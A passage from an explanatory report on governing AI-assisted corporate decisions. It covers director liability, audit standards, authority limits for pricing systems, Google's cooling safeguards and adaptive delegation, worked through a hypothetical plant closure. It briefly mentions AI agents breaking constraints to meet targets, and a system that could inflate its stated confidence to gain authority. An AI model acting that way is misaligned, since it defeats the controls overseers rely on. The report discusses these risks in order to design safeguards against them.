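Montagnani and Passador want to know whether directors really exercised judgement, but in an oversight case the court asks only whether they honestly tried to oversee the firm. A board that receives regular reports and responds to them is therefore fairly safe, even if its responses turn out to be inadequate. This weakens the argument that personal liability makes directors careful.

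The threat of a lawsuit may still change how a firm organises itself. The first Boeing case led to a safety committee and regular reports, which later protected the directors but did not prevent the accident. Insurance may also affect how boards behave. The Mondaq article reports that some insurers now want to exclude AI-related claims from directors' liability policies, while others charge more to cover them. A director without cover might have to pay for a legal defence even if the claim fails.

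For most decisions, however, a firm that wants accountable directors and managers will have to supply the consequences itself, through appraisals, pay and reappointment.

### Human review of dismissals in California

Legislators can also require a human decision directly. In 2026 the California Legislature passed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026), it would be the first law of its kind in the United States if enacted.

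The bill would also require a person to review and corroborate any decision for which a system had been the primary evaluator, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*. Workers would have a right to know that the employer had used AI, and could ask to see the data behind the decision. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) reported on 3 September that the bill had gone to the governor, Gavin Newsom. In October 2025 he vetoed a broader predecessor that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive quotes his objection that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even the most harmless tools. Employers should check the bill's final status before planning around it.

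Like the EU AI Act, such a rule would probably not apply to the closure of Centre itself, but it would apply to a system that chose which of Centre's employees to dismiss.

The duty to corroborate is the most demanding part of the bill, if employers take it seriously. A manager who only rechecks the data behind a low score has corroborated very little. Proper corroboration would require separate evidence, such as a supervisor's account or the employee's reply. If the system had counted sick leave as unauthorised absence, the employee could point this out at once, but rechecking the data might never reveal it.

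### Approvers who only absorb the blame

Holding a named person accountable for a decision can be unfair to that person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation and its designers.

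The manufacturer might ask a human resources officer to approve 200 dismissals in an afternoon. She would see each employee's score but not the data behind it, and her manager would already have told the board that the list was final. If a court later found the dismissals unlawful, the firm could say that a human had reviewed every one. Senior people can be in the same position, like the minister whose briefing on the West Coast rail franchise misstated the risk of default.

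Supporters of accountability can accept all of this and reply that the firm has made the wrong person accountable. Taking the officer's name off the dismissals would not help the employees, and it would leave nobody to answer their questions. The remedy is to equip approvers to make a real decision. For the closure of Centre, they would need to see the main assumptions and the runner-up plans, have enough time to question the people who supplied them, and be able to refuse or delay without damaging their own careers.

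If the firm will not provide these things, responsibility should move to whoever withheld them. An executive who gives the officer one afternoon for 200 cases has in effect decided that nobody will review them, and should sign the dismissals personally.

Even a well-informed approver with real power may miss a bad recommendation, and only experiments can establish how often that happens.

### Responsibility for the choice, the model, the data and the execution

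A closure can go wrong in several ways, and the person who approved it did not control all of them. A firm can make accountability fairer by dividing it before it acts:

| Part | Who answers at the manufacturer | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | The board, and the chief executive who proposed the closure | Choosing the lowest average cost without asking about the worst case |
| Model | The head of the team that built it, with the validator answering for the review | Leaving out redundancy pay |
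| Data | The owner of each figure in the register | Counting rent as a saving when the lease has four years left |
| Execution | The operations director | Shutting Centre before South can make 80,000 units |

Suppose the firm closes Centre and the following year costs €57.0m instead of the predicted €54.0m, counting lost sales at €400 a unit. Of the extra €3.0m, €1.6m came from lost sales, because demand was 184,000 units and 4,000 went unmet. Another €1.0m went on Centre's lease, which the model had counted as a saving. The remaining €0.4m arose because South's units cost €130 each instead of €125.

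The sales director is accountable for the forecast and the finance director for the lease. South's costs need investigation. If €125 was never realistic at full output, the fault is in the data, but if South could have met that figure with better planning, the fault is in the execution.

The board's choice of Centre cost the firm about €0.8m, not the full €3.0m overrun, because closing South would have cost €56.24m at demand of 184,000. The directors might reasonably be held accountable for none of that loss if they had asked about the lease and received a wrong answer. If nobody had asked, they would share the blame with the finance director.

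Dividing responsibility can also leave gaps. The forecast error, the lease and South's higher costs would not individually have changed the best choice, but the forecast error and the lease together were enough to make closing South cheaper. Sales and finance could each correctly show that their mistake alone was too small to change the choice. The chief executive who proposed the closure has to answer for how the figures combine, because neither the sales director nor the finance director was responsible for both.

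## The case for independent audit

The chief executive who proposed closing Centre is also accountable for how the figures fit together. Everyone else the board could ask has a stake in the plan too. The modelling team built the model, finance supplied the €17m of savings, and operations promised that South could double its output. They may all be honest, but people who have worked on a plan for months tend to find its evidence convincing. Supporters of independent audit argue that those who built, bought or sponsored a system should never be the only source of evidence that it works. Someone without a stake must be able to open the decision file and test its contents.

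Software can make this problem worse. Think Insights' *Independent AI Assurance for Boards*, an August 2026 commentary, describes a "closed assurance loop", in which the same connected systems produce a result, record how they produced it, and supply the main proof that the record is right. The manufacturer's log might show that the solver read South's capacity as 80,000 units and used that figure correctly, even if South could make no more than 70,000.

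An auditor needs evidence prepared by people outside the closure team, such as South's overtime sheets and repair invoices from its busiest months. Running a second model on the same file as the first is not an independent check, because any wrong figure for South would carry over into its results.

### What different auditors can conclude

Directors can easily take comfort from the wrong kind of audit. Four are relevant to the closure:

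| Type | Question | What it could establish about closing Centre | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Did the firm follow its own rules, and do its controls work? | The approved model, data and constraints produced the recommendation, and the firm dealt with objections before acting | Whether Centre is the right plant to close |
| External financial audit | Do the accounts give a fair picture? | The accounts treat the costs of closure properly | Whether the closure was wise, or the model behind it sound |
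| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Does the firm's system for managing AI meet the standard? | The firm had general procedures for assessing and monitoring its AI | Whether this recommendation is any good |
| Commissioned review of one decision | Whatever the client asks | Whether the evidence favours closing Centre over the alternatives | Anything outside the terms of reference |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, is the one most likely to mislead. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, roles, risk assessments and procedures for correcting problems. An outside body audits these arrangements and issues a certificate for a stated scope. The manufacturer could hold a valid certificate that covers only its customer-service chatbot. Even if the scope includes the closure model, the certifier will not have checked whether South can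 make a unit for €125.

Only a commissioned review addresses the board's question. An outside specialist can build a separate model, consider options that the analysts left out, and judge how strong the case for closing Centre is. But the client chooses the question and pays the fee. If the chief executive asks the reviewer to "confirm the savings from closing Centre", the report may never mention South. The board's audit committee should therefore appoint the reviewer and write the terms. It should also do this early. The Laidlaw Inquiry examined one decision in great detail, but only after the West Coast rail competition had collapsed.

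### An internal audit of the closure

Internal auditors are employed by the firm, so their independence depends on whom they report to and what else they have worked on. An auditor who helped to choose the model's constraints, for example, should not audit them. Think Insights accepts that internal auditors can provide independent assurance on AI if they have the skills, access to the evidence and enough standing to challenge management.

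The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, has begun to issue mandatory rules on particular subjects, called Topical Requirements. IIA Belgium's *Topical Requirements for internal auditing* (2026) explains that auditors must apply a requirement whenever its subject comes up in an assurance engagement. KPMG's *IIA Topical Requirements for internal auditing* (2026) lists cybersecurity, third parties and organisational behaviour as the first subjects. The third-party requirement could apply if the manufacturer bought its model from a supplier. The IIA also has a framework for auditing AI itself, but this is guidance and not mandatory. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) describes new tools to go with the framework, including questionnaires for management, the audit committee and the board.

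More detailed advice comes from COSO, a US committee of accounting and auditing bodies whose 2013 internal control framework many companies use. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) advises firms to treat an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence. The guidance excludes rule-based automation, so it is a better fit for an agent that formulates the closure problem than for a conventional solver, though most of the advice would suit either. An internal auditor could turn the advice into five tests for the closure.

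The auditor first looks for wrong figures by tracing the model's inputs to documents that existed before the project, starting with the figures that matter most in the assumption register. She traces the €17m to Centre's ledger and then to the lease, which has four years left. She then looks for missing costs, such as redundancy pay, by checking whether each cost in a year of Centre's payments and in the staff's employment terms appears in the model.

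Walker and Fallon Smith, writing in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA in March 2026, reduce every control framework to completeness, accuracy and timeliness. The figure of €400 per unit of unmet demand might fail on timeliness, because it dates from 2022. In a similar example from COSO, a finance team's cash-flow scenarios used outdated payment terms from a customer contract. The remedy was to make every forecast take its terms from a checked store of current contracts.

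Next, she reruns the frozen version, which is the exact code, data, settings and solver release that produced the board's figures. The rerun should produce the same recommendation, to close Centre at €54.0m. If it doesn't, somebody changed something after the original run, or the file is not the one used for the board paper.

Auditors should also check the solver's settings. On large problems, analysts often let a solver stop once it has proved that its answer is within a chosen percentage of the best possible. With a 5% tolerance, the solver could return the plan to close South, which costs 3.3% more than closing Centre, and still report it as "optimal".

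Because a language-model agent's output can vary between runs, the firm has to keep the optimisation problem the agent wrote, not only the prompt. For uses with a significant impact, COSO also recommends logging prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, parameters and plugins. A successful rerun shows that the result is genuine, but it would not detect a wrong cost for South, which would produce the same €54.0m every time.

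The third test compares the constraints in the frozen file with the ones that management approved. Suppose the chief executive had approved a rule that the open plants must be able to make at least 185,000 units, to leave some room for growth, and an analyst dropped it while fixing an error. With Centre closed, the other two plants can make only 180,000, so the rule would have excluded that plan and made closing South the recommendation. With the rule missing, the solver would still report that closing Centre satisfied every constraint.

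The auditor then looks at what happened to the validator's objections. Suppose the log entry on the €2.1m gap between the model's total and last year's accounts now reads "Resolved: head-office overhead". She would ask who wrote that, whether the validator agreed, and which ledger entries support it. If finance can trace only €0.2m to head office and the other €1.9m turns out to be maintenance at South, closing South is €0.1m a year cheaper than closing Centre. COSO suggests that firms record disagreements between reviewers and log each problem with its cause, the correction and the result of a retest. If the project's sponsor closed an objection without a retest, the auditor treats it as unresolved.

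Finally, the auditor tests whether approval came before action. The minutes might show that the board approved closing Centre on 14 September. If purchasing had cancelled Centre's supply of raw materials on 2 September, the directors voted on a plan that was already under way, and keeping Centre would have meant finding a new supplier. The auditor should get the cancellation date from the supplier's correspondence or the bank, since the project team could have edited its own records. She would also check that the firm is carrying out the version of the plan the board approved and not a later one.

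The first four tests are most useful before the board votes. Internal auditors often arrive months later, which is tolerable for a process the firm will repeat but of little help once a plant has shut. If they are involved earlier, executives may present their work as an endorsement of the closure. The auditor's report should state whether the recommendation came from approved inputs and leave the choice to the board.

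### When the external auditor becomes involved

The external auditor must examine how the closure changes the accounts. Under international accounting rules, a firm normally records a provision for restructuring costs once it has a detailed plan and has either announced it to those affected or started carrying it out. If the board votes in December and tells nobody until January, the December accounts will usually not include this provision. The firm must also test whether Centre's equipment is still worth its book value, and write down any stock that will now sell for less than it cost.

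These figures are estimates, which management makes by applying a method and assumptions to data. Auditors in many countries test them under ISA 540, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Suppose Centre's equipment has a book value of €12m and finance expects to sell it for €5m after selling costs, a write-down of €7m. IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised)* gives the auditor three ways to test the €5m, and requires at least one of them:

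- Look at later events. If the firm sells the equipment for €4m before the auditor signs the report, €5m was probably too high.
- Test how management made the estimate. The auditor would ask whether a dealer's price list is a suitable method, whether a sale within six months is a realistic assumption, and whether the list of machines matches those on the factory floor.
- Make a separate estimate. If the auditor's valuer puts the equipment at €3m to €4.5m, the auditor would press for a write-down of at least €7.5m.

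Auditors must not design these tests to favour evidence that supports management. They also look for signs of bias in the methods, assumptions and data that management chose. For instance, it would be suspicious if finance assumed demand of 180,000 units in the closure paper but 190,000 when testing whether South's equipment had kept its value. Finally, the auditor has to weigh all the evidence, including any that contradicts management's figure. The revised standard strengthened this step, according to IAASB's *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026). AS 2501, the US counterpart for listed companies, offers the same three approaches.

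If an AI system contributed to the estimate, the auditor will want to know how much management depended on it. COSO says a firm relies on AI when its output forms part of the evidence for a control over financial reporting. If an agent valued the equipment and the finance director approved the €5m after reading only the agent's output, the firm should keep the prompt, configuration and model version as evidence. If she redid the calculation herself, less documentation may be enough.

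A firm can receive a clean audit opinion even if its closure model is badly flawed. Centre's lease has four years left, so the accounts should still show the rent the firm owes. The auditor can confirm that they do and sign the opinion, although the model that persuaded the board counted the same rent as a saving.

### The board's declaration on controls

If the manufacturer had its main listing in London, its directors would also have to report publicly on its controls. Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, as revised for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, requires the board to describe how it monitored and reviewed the firm's risk management and internal controls. The board must also declare whether the material controls were effective on the balance sheet date, and describe any that were not, with the remedy. Companies must follow the Code or explain why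 they have not.

Material controls can be operational as well as financial, so the procedure for approving a plant closure could be one of them. Each board decides which of its controls are material. According to RSM UK's *Internal controls requirements of the UK Corporate Governance Code*, the official guidance suggests considering risks that could threaten the business model and risks from new technologies such as AI. The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, believes most companies have identified between 30 and 50 material controls, according to its short guide for companies, *Provision 29 Mythbuster*.

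The board's declaration covers only whether controls were effective on the balance sheet date. Suppose the manufacturer approved the closure in March using a model with a missing constraint, then fixed its approval procedure in October. The board could properly declare the control effective in its December accounts, because the FRC does not expect companies to report a failure they have fixed by the balance sheet date, unless it had already become public.

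The code doesn't require anyone outside the firm to test the control, though boards may commission external assurance. The FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026), a separate guide to the auditor's duties, explains that the audit opinion does not cover the declaration. The auditor reads it and considers whether it conflicts with the accounts or with anything learned during the audit. Even a significant weakness in the same area as the control does not necessarily contradict the declaration. According to Ankura's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements*, if the auditor finds a serious conflict and the directors refuse to correct the declaration, the auditor may describe the problem in the audit report.

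Auditors will soon have to disclose a little more. The FRC (2026) has revised its standards so that auditors of companies under the code must explain how the company's controls affected the audit and report any very serious deficiencies. The changes take effect from 15 December 2026, and Perivan, in *FRC reforms will make UK auditors' reports clearer and more revealing* (2026), expects most companies to first report under them in 2028. The accountancy body ICAEW warns in *Revised auditor reporting standards* (2026) that readers could misunderstand the new disclosures. An investor might well read a paragraph about controls as a judgement on all of them, including those the auditor never tested.

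### Audit as ritual

Critics doubt that independent audit gives a firm more control over its decisions. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He argued that auditors can seldom inspect the work itself, so they inspect the systems meant to control it. Managers learn what the auditors look for and produce it. This makes the organisation easier to audit but not necessarily better run, and people tend to respond to the next failure by calling for more audits.

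At the manufacturer, for example, the closure team could assemble a 200-page decision file with every signature in place, although nobody had walked round South to see whether it could double its output. Public reporting on controls gives the critics some support. Forvis Mazars' *Provision 29* cites an FRC review from November 2025 in which only 40% of companies gave meaningful detail on what their review of controls had covered or who had carried it out. Some of the others may have done thorough reviews and described them badly, but shareholders could not have told which ones from the reports.

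Frimpong (2026) goes further than Power, arguing in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that adding governance can reduce a firm's control over its AI in four ways. Authority spreads across so many departments that nobody can decide. New committees can advise but not veto. Control passes to outside suppliers while the firm stays accountable. Each extra layer of approval slows intervention. At the manufacturer, the risk committee, the AI committee and internal audit might each note that South's capacity was doubtful and assume that one of the others could stop the closure.

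Frimpong presents six propositions but does not test them, and he states that they need systematic testing across industries. His evidence that AI oversight is often weak and merely advisory comes from an earlier study he wrote with Botchey, *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026). That study's abstract leaves the link between governance arrangements and outcomes such as compliance to future research. The study can support the claim that many oversight roles lack power, but not the claim that creating more of them takes power away. Firms with the most complicated AI might have both more committees and less control, without the committees being the cause.

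Frimpong's remedies are also close to what supporters of audit want. He asks for independent validation, contractual rights to audit suppliers, and oversight bodies that can pause a deployment or demand a technical fix. So he is objecting to auditors who can only write reports. The audit committee could address this objection by agreeing before the audit starts which findings will halt the closure. If the frozen model gave a different answer, or a validator's objection remained unresolved, the firm would not send the redundancy notices until the board had met again.

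Power's objection is a reason to change what auditors test. COSO describes the aim of documentation as "traceability, not paperwork", but a traceable decision can still be a bad one. An auditor who only checks for signatures will reward a team that is good at collecting them. A team will find it harder to prepare for an auditor who reruns the model, compares South's repair invoices with the €125 and takes dates from the supplier's letters. She can also test whether the firm has the control described in its file, by asking the operations director to suspend the removal of Centre's machines for a day and timing how long the order takes to reach the contractors. A year later, the audit committee can count how many findings changed a decision. A count of zero means either that the firm is very well run or that the audits are a formality.

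This reply also rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. COSO suggests many controls and metrics but gives no figures on whether firms that adopt them make better decisions. The case for independent audit still seems good for a plant closure, because the tests cost little compared with shutting the wrong plant, and a dropped constraint or an unpaid lease is the kind of mistake they would find.

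The case for independent audit is much weaker for decisions that a firm makes by the million. Nobody could trace the inputs of every stock order before it goes out. An auditor could examine a sample afterwards, but the firm would already have bought the stock.

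## The case for approving limits instead of individual recommendations

Alibaba's ordering system covers at least a million product-warehouse pairs. If each pair needed one order a day and a reviewer spent ten seconds on each order, the company would need about 350 full-time reviewers, and ten seconds is too short to find a mistake the software missed. People who favour authority limits think that a firm gains nothing by pretending to review such decisions one by one, and that its managers should instead approve the objective, the limits within which the system may act alone, and the conditions under which it must stop.

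Firms already set limits like this for their staff. A purchasing manager might sign orders of up to €50,000 and need the finance director's signature for anything larger. The board never sees the small orders, but it set the limit and can lower it.

### Limits for a pricing system

Suppose the manufacturer also sells 4,000 spare parts online, worth €40m a year, and a system sets their prices. The firm might approve these limits:

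| Limit on | Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Size | No change of more than 5% | An error that turns €100 into €10 |
| Rate of change | One change per part per day | Ten permitted changes in an hour |
| Cumulative effect | No price more than 10% from the last one a manager approved, and no more than 2% for the sales-weighted average of all parts | Many small changes that add up to a large one |
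| Permitted data | Costs, stock and past orders only | Prices based on customers' personal data |
| Reversibility | New prices apply only to orders for delivery within 30 days | A pricing error that binds the firm for a year |

The limit on each change is weak without the cumulative limit. Take a part that costs €70 to make and sells for €100. If the system cuts the price by 5% every day, after a week the price is €69.83 and the firm is selling at a loss, although every cut was within the limit. If the system raises the price by 5% a day instead, it passes €200 on the fifteenth day. With the cumulative limit, the price has to stay between €90 and €110 until a manager approves a new starting point. The software must not reset the starting point itself, because if it did so each month using the current price, the price could reach €314 after a year.

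Small changes also add up across products. One wrong exchange rate could lead the system to cut all 4,000 prices by 5% on the same morning. Each cut would pass the check on individual prices, but if customers bought the same quantities, the firm would lose revenue at a rate of €2m a year. The 2% limit on the average price change would prevent most of that loss.

Managers still have to choose the objective carefully, because it determines where prices settle within the limits. A system that maximises this month's profit will probably raise the price of any part that customers cannot buy elsewhere. If 1,500 parts reach their upper limit, whoever chose the 10% limit is in effect setting those prices and should review them.

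### From recommendations to automatic control at Google

Google moved from approving individual recommendations to approving limits for cooling its data centres. In 2016 Google reported that recommendations from a machine-learning system had cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a live test. Data-centre managers decided whether to carry out each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

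The operators had learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the load across more equipment, but carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). By August 2018 the system was acting directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions, and chose the ones that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints.

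Google built eight safeguards around the AI. Before acting, the system discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against constraints that the operators set. The data centre's local controls then check those actions against their own constraints. Software monitors the plant for violations and keeps the cloud system in constant contact with the equipment. If the AI violates a constraint, control passes automatically but gradually to a neutral state, so that the equipment does not change suddenly. The old rules remain available as a backup, and operators can override the AI or switch it off at any time.

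Google also kept the system within a narrow operating range at first. Gamble and Gao accept that this reduced the savings, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The developers measured savings against past performance, so other changes at the data centres may account for some of them. Outsiders know little about the controller, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning because it lacks a public primary source.

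Better evidence comes from a later trial at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, alternated daily between the AI and a conventional controller for three months. They excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Under the AI, the cooling systems used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building.

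The trial also showed that good limits are hard to write. The software could guarantee that the AI stayed within 59 limits on its actions, such as equipment settings. Another 24 limits applied to later sensor readings, such as temperatures, which the software could only predict. Similarly, the manufacturer can guarantee that no price will change by more than 5%, but not that no customer will leave.

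Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily recognise a violation but struggled to list every rule in advance. Some combinations of rules left the AI with no permitted action, and others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. A firm should therefore test its limits on past decisions before relying on them, to see how often they would have blocked a sensible one.

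### Making approval a condition of acting

A limit is useful only if the system cannot act outside it, and AI agents sometimes break constraints to meet a target. Seck prefers required approval, or governed execution, to checking a system's output afterwards, because an action can take a route the checker does not cover.

The difference is clearest when the checking program fails. Suppose the pricing system publishes prices straight to the online shop, and a second program scans them and alerts a manager to any change above 5%. If the second program crashes on a Friday night, wrong prices could stay up all weekend. If the shop instead accepts only prices with a valid approval, a crash in the approval program leaves Friday's prices in place.

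Seck built a system on this principle for deciding cases such as appeals against a health insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. Once the AI has worked through a case, a separate step chooses one of four levels of review. At the lowest level, the decision takes effect at once. At the second level, it also takes effect at once, but people check a sample of these decisions. The two highest levels suspend the case until a person has reviewed it. The step can raise a case above its default level but never lower it. The system also keeps a log in which each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so if anyone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match.

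Seck reports that the system decided 10 of 11 test appeals correctly, but the case-by-case results show nine. By that case-by-case count, two standard ways of prompting a language model got five and four right. Seck's system suspended both cases it got wrong, while the other methods flagged none of their 13 errors.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The two rival methods had no way to suspend a case, so they could not have flagged anything. Seck's system suspended seven of the 11 cases, and a random seven would have included both errors 38% of the time. Seck also chose cases that test the weaknesses the system was meant to fix. The test shows that software can enforce a stop, but 11 cases are too few to show that it stops the right ones.

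### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

Fixed limits give the same freedom to a system that has worked well for a year and one that started to fail yesterday. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes changing a system's authority continuously. The firm keeps a reference process, an independently validated method that could do the job without the AI, and blends the two recommendations:

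action taken = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The weight α on the AI's recommendation lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.3 and the AI recommends €110 for a part that the manufacturer's usual cost-plus formula prices at €100, the manufacturer charges €103.

The firm chooses α using a running estimate of conditions it cannot observe directly, such as whether the market is normal or weak. The AI reads data and news and produces three separate outputs: a probability for each condition, a recommended action and a statement of its confidence. The firm combines the probabilities with its earlier estimate using Bayes' rule.

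For example, suppose the manufacturer thought yesterday that the market had an 80% chance of being normal. From experience, a normal market stays normal the next day 90% of the time, and a weak one recovers 30% of the time. Before consulting the AI, today's chance of a normal market is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

If the AI's evidence gives a normal market a probability of 0.4 and a weak one 0.6, the updated chance is

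(0.4 × 0.78) ÷ (0.4 × 0.78 + 0.6 × 0.22) ≈ 0.70

Dixon then calculates a measure called Belief-at-Risk:

Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C

H is the firm's uncertainty about the condition, from 0 when it is sure to 1 when all conditions are equally likely. D measures how far the estimate has moved since the previous period, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. C is the expected loss. For the manufacturer, H is about 0.88 and D is 0.03. If a weak market would cost it €100,000 and a normal one nothing, C is €29,700 and Belief-at-Risk is about €27,000.

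The policy picks α from a short list to get the best expected result over time, after deducting penalties for operational risk, Belief-at-Risk multiplied by α, distance from the reference recommendation, and intervening. A cautious board can raise the Belief-at-Risk penalty without changing the AI. When Dixon raised it fivefold in a test on past market data, the AI's average weight fell from 0.75 to 0.54.

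Under this formula, if the manufacturer became certain that the market was weak, H would be zero and so would Belief-at-Risk, even though the expected loss would be €100,000. The firm would then depend on the penalty for operational risk to restrain the AI.

### Why the AI's stated confidence does not count

Dixon proves that α stays the same if the AI reports more confidence while its evidence, recommendation and past reliability do not change. This is because the quantity that the policy maximises does not include stated confidence. It is left out because a badly calibrated system could otherwise gain authority by reporting high confidence. Confidence could still count if past results showed that it predicted accuracy.

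On the market data, raising the AI's reported confidence from 0.03 to 0.23 left the weight given to the AI at 0.76. Improving the quality of its evidence, with reported confidence fixed, raised the weight from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended. But the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, its return relative to its risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08 over the same range.

Dixon also simulated 500 investment histories for each of four levels of AI quality:

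| AI quality | Growth a year, reference alone | Growth a year, AI alone | Growth a year, blend | Largest fall, AI alone | Largest fall, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% | 34.8% | 12.5% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.1% | 9.9% |
| Consistently good | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 14.5% | 10.1% |

The blend lowers annual growth by 2.8 percentage points when the AI is consistently good and prevents a loss of 8.1 points when the AI is fragile. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the firm thinks a failure is.

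Dixon compared the policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed weight and a confidence threshold. The policy scored best at three of the four quality levels on the objective it was built to maximise, but it only tied with the confidence threshold on Sharpe ratio. A firm with a pricing system could reasonably start with a fixed weight and a rule for reducing it.

### Staged release, rollback and the power to stop

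The manufacturer could release its pricing system in stages. The first month is a shadow run, in which the system calculates prices but the shop does not use them. Seck's software also supports this. Managers then apply the system's recommendations by hand to 200 parts. Next, the system sets those 200 prices itself, within 2% of the approved ones, and finally it prices all 4,000 parts within the full limits. The firm should write down the results it requires before each step, such as four weeks without a breach, because people who are enthusiastic about a project can easily excuse a bad month.

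Rollback here means restoring the last approved price list, which takes minutes but does not cancel orders that customers have already placed. Limits help the board estimate the possible loss. Sales average about €110,000 a day, and the average price can fall by at most 2%, so a fault that goes unnoticed for a three-day weekend would cost about €6,600 if customers bought the same quantities. Directors can judge whether that loss is acceptable much more easily than they can assess a pricing algorithm.

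The firm also has to name someone on each shift who can stop the system without asking permission or proving that it is faulty. A needless stop means slightly worse prices for a few hours. Only a manager who has seen what caused the stop should be able to restart the system.

Stopping the system is safe only while the firm can still manage without it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, give the example of insurance underwriters who rely on a recommendation engine for ten years and lose their independent judgement. The manufacturer could guard against this by having staff price a few dozen parts by hand each month.

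### What to record before acting

A year later, someone will ask whether the pricing system was worth its cost. Srivastava and Sah warn that firms often cannot answer because they did not collect the necessary evidence at the start and cannot recover it later.

They imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and both measure its accuracy at 94%. Only the first can tell whether the AI improved diagnosis, because it introduced the AI in a random order that allows comparison with earlier practice and recorded every case in which a clinician disagreed with it. The other hospital let clinicians use the AI wherever they found it helpful.

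The manufacturer could do the same by leaving 400 randomly chosen parts on the old pricing formula. If profit rises by 5% on those parts and by 6% on the rest, the system probably caused about one percentage point of the increase. If the firm had moved all 4,000 parts at once, it might have credited the system with the whole 6%. Parts that customers treat as substitutes need to be in the same group, or a price change in one group will shift sales in the other.

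From the first day, the firm should also record the system's version, each price it recommended, the price customers paid, and every override with its reason. Field studies of overrides depend on this kind of record. Without a record of the overrides, nobody can separate the system's performance from that of the managers who corrected it.

Srivastava and Sah add that a firm should decide in advance how much confidence the evidence must justify before it acts, and set that threshold higher when the stakes are higher. They treat permission to operate and continued funding as separate decisions, because a safe system may not be worth its cost. Evidence also goes out of date as markets and models change, so a pricing limit approved on last year's data should have an expiry date.

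The paper proposing the framework does not specify how to calculate Conf, and it acknowledges that nobody has tested whether firms that follow the framework make better decisions. But the advice to keep a comparison group does not depend on the framework, and Luo and colleagues' use of alternate days shows that it can work in practice.

### What survives for a plant closure

Critics object that limits, like validation, suit routine decisions but fail for rare, large or irreversible ones. The manufacturer has no earlier closures to base a safe range on. It also cannot close 30% of a plant, so it cannot blend the AI's answer with a reference process.

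The objection is largely right. The cooling project itself left the order in which chillers switched on out of the AI's control, because that order could change only every few weeks and judging its effects would have meant predicting weeks ahead. A sensible limit for the manufacturer would bar any system from taking an action that costs over €1m or takes more than a month to reverse. That limit would send the decision on closing Centre to the board but would not help the directors make it.

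Several parts of the approach are still useful. The board can approve the objective, the constraints and the list of options before anyone runs the solver, so that nobody can adjust them to produce a preferred answer. It can also require its approval before anyone acts on a recommendation. For example, if the purchasing software is set to block cancellation of Centre's raw material orders without a recorded board decision, the closure cannot start early.

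The directors can also stage the closure, with the steps hardest to reverse last. The firm would first move production to South, then issue the redundancy notices, then sell Centre's machines. The directors might require managers to bring the plan back to them if South makes fewer than 20,000 units in a quarter before the notices go out, or if the demand forecast rises above 186,200. The firm should file the original cost forecast before the first step, because it will have no identical site still open for comparison.

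Cumulative limits matter for closures as well, because a plant can close gradually without anyone deciding to close it. Suppose the monthly planning system may cut a plant's output by up to 5% a month without approval. Centre, which made 60,000 units last year, could be producing at a rate of about 32,400 a year after twelve months. Its fixed costs per unit would have risen from €283 to €524, and the plant would seem to the board to have failed. If output could fall no more than 15% below the last approved plan, the fourth monthly cut would need approval.

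## Does passing the system's own checks make a decision sound and governable?

Suppose the manufacturer's board approved the objective and constraints in advance, and the solver's optimal plan closes the Centre plant. The demand forecaster has a good record, and the plan satisfies every constraint. Supporters of validation think the board has most of what it needs to decide, while critics think it may still close the wrong plant.

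A failed check is a good reason to stop, but passing every check is weaker evidence of a sound decision than it seems. This is partly because when a plan is chosen for having the best score, that score is likely to overstate how well the plan will perform.

### The optimizer's curse

Every score contains some error, so the plan with the best score is often one whose errors happened to be favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a firm should expect its chosen plan to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average.

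The effect is easiest to see when all the plans are equally good. Suppose the estimates of their annual savings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of €2m. The plan with the highest estimate is then the one with the most favourable error.

| Equally good plans compared | Expected largest error, in standard deviations | How much better the winner looks than it is |
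|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | €1.7m |
| 10 | 1.54 | €3.1m |
| 30 | 2.04 | €4.1m |
| 100 | 2.51 | €5.0m |

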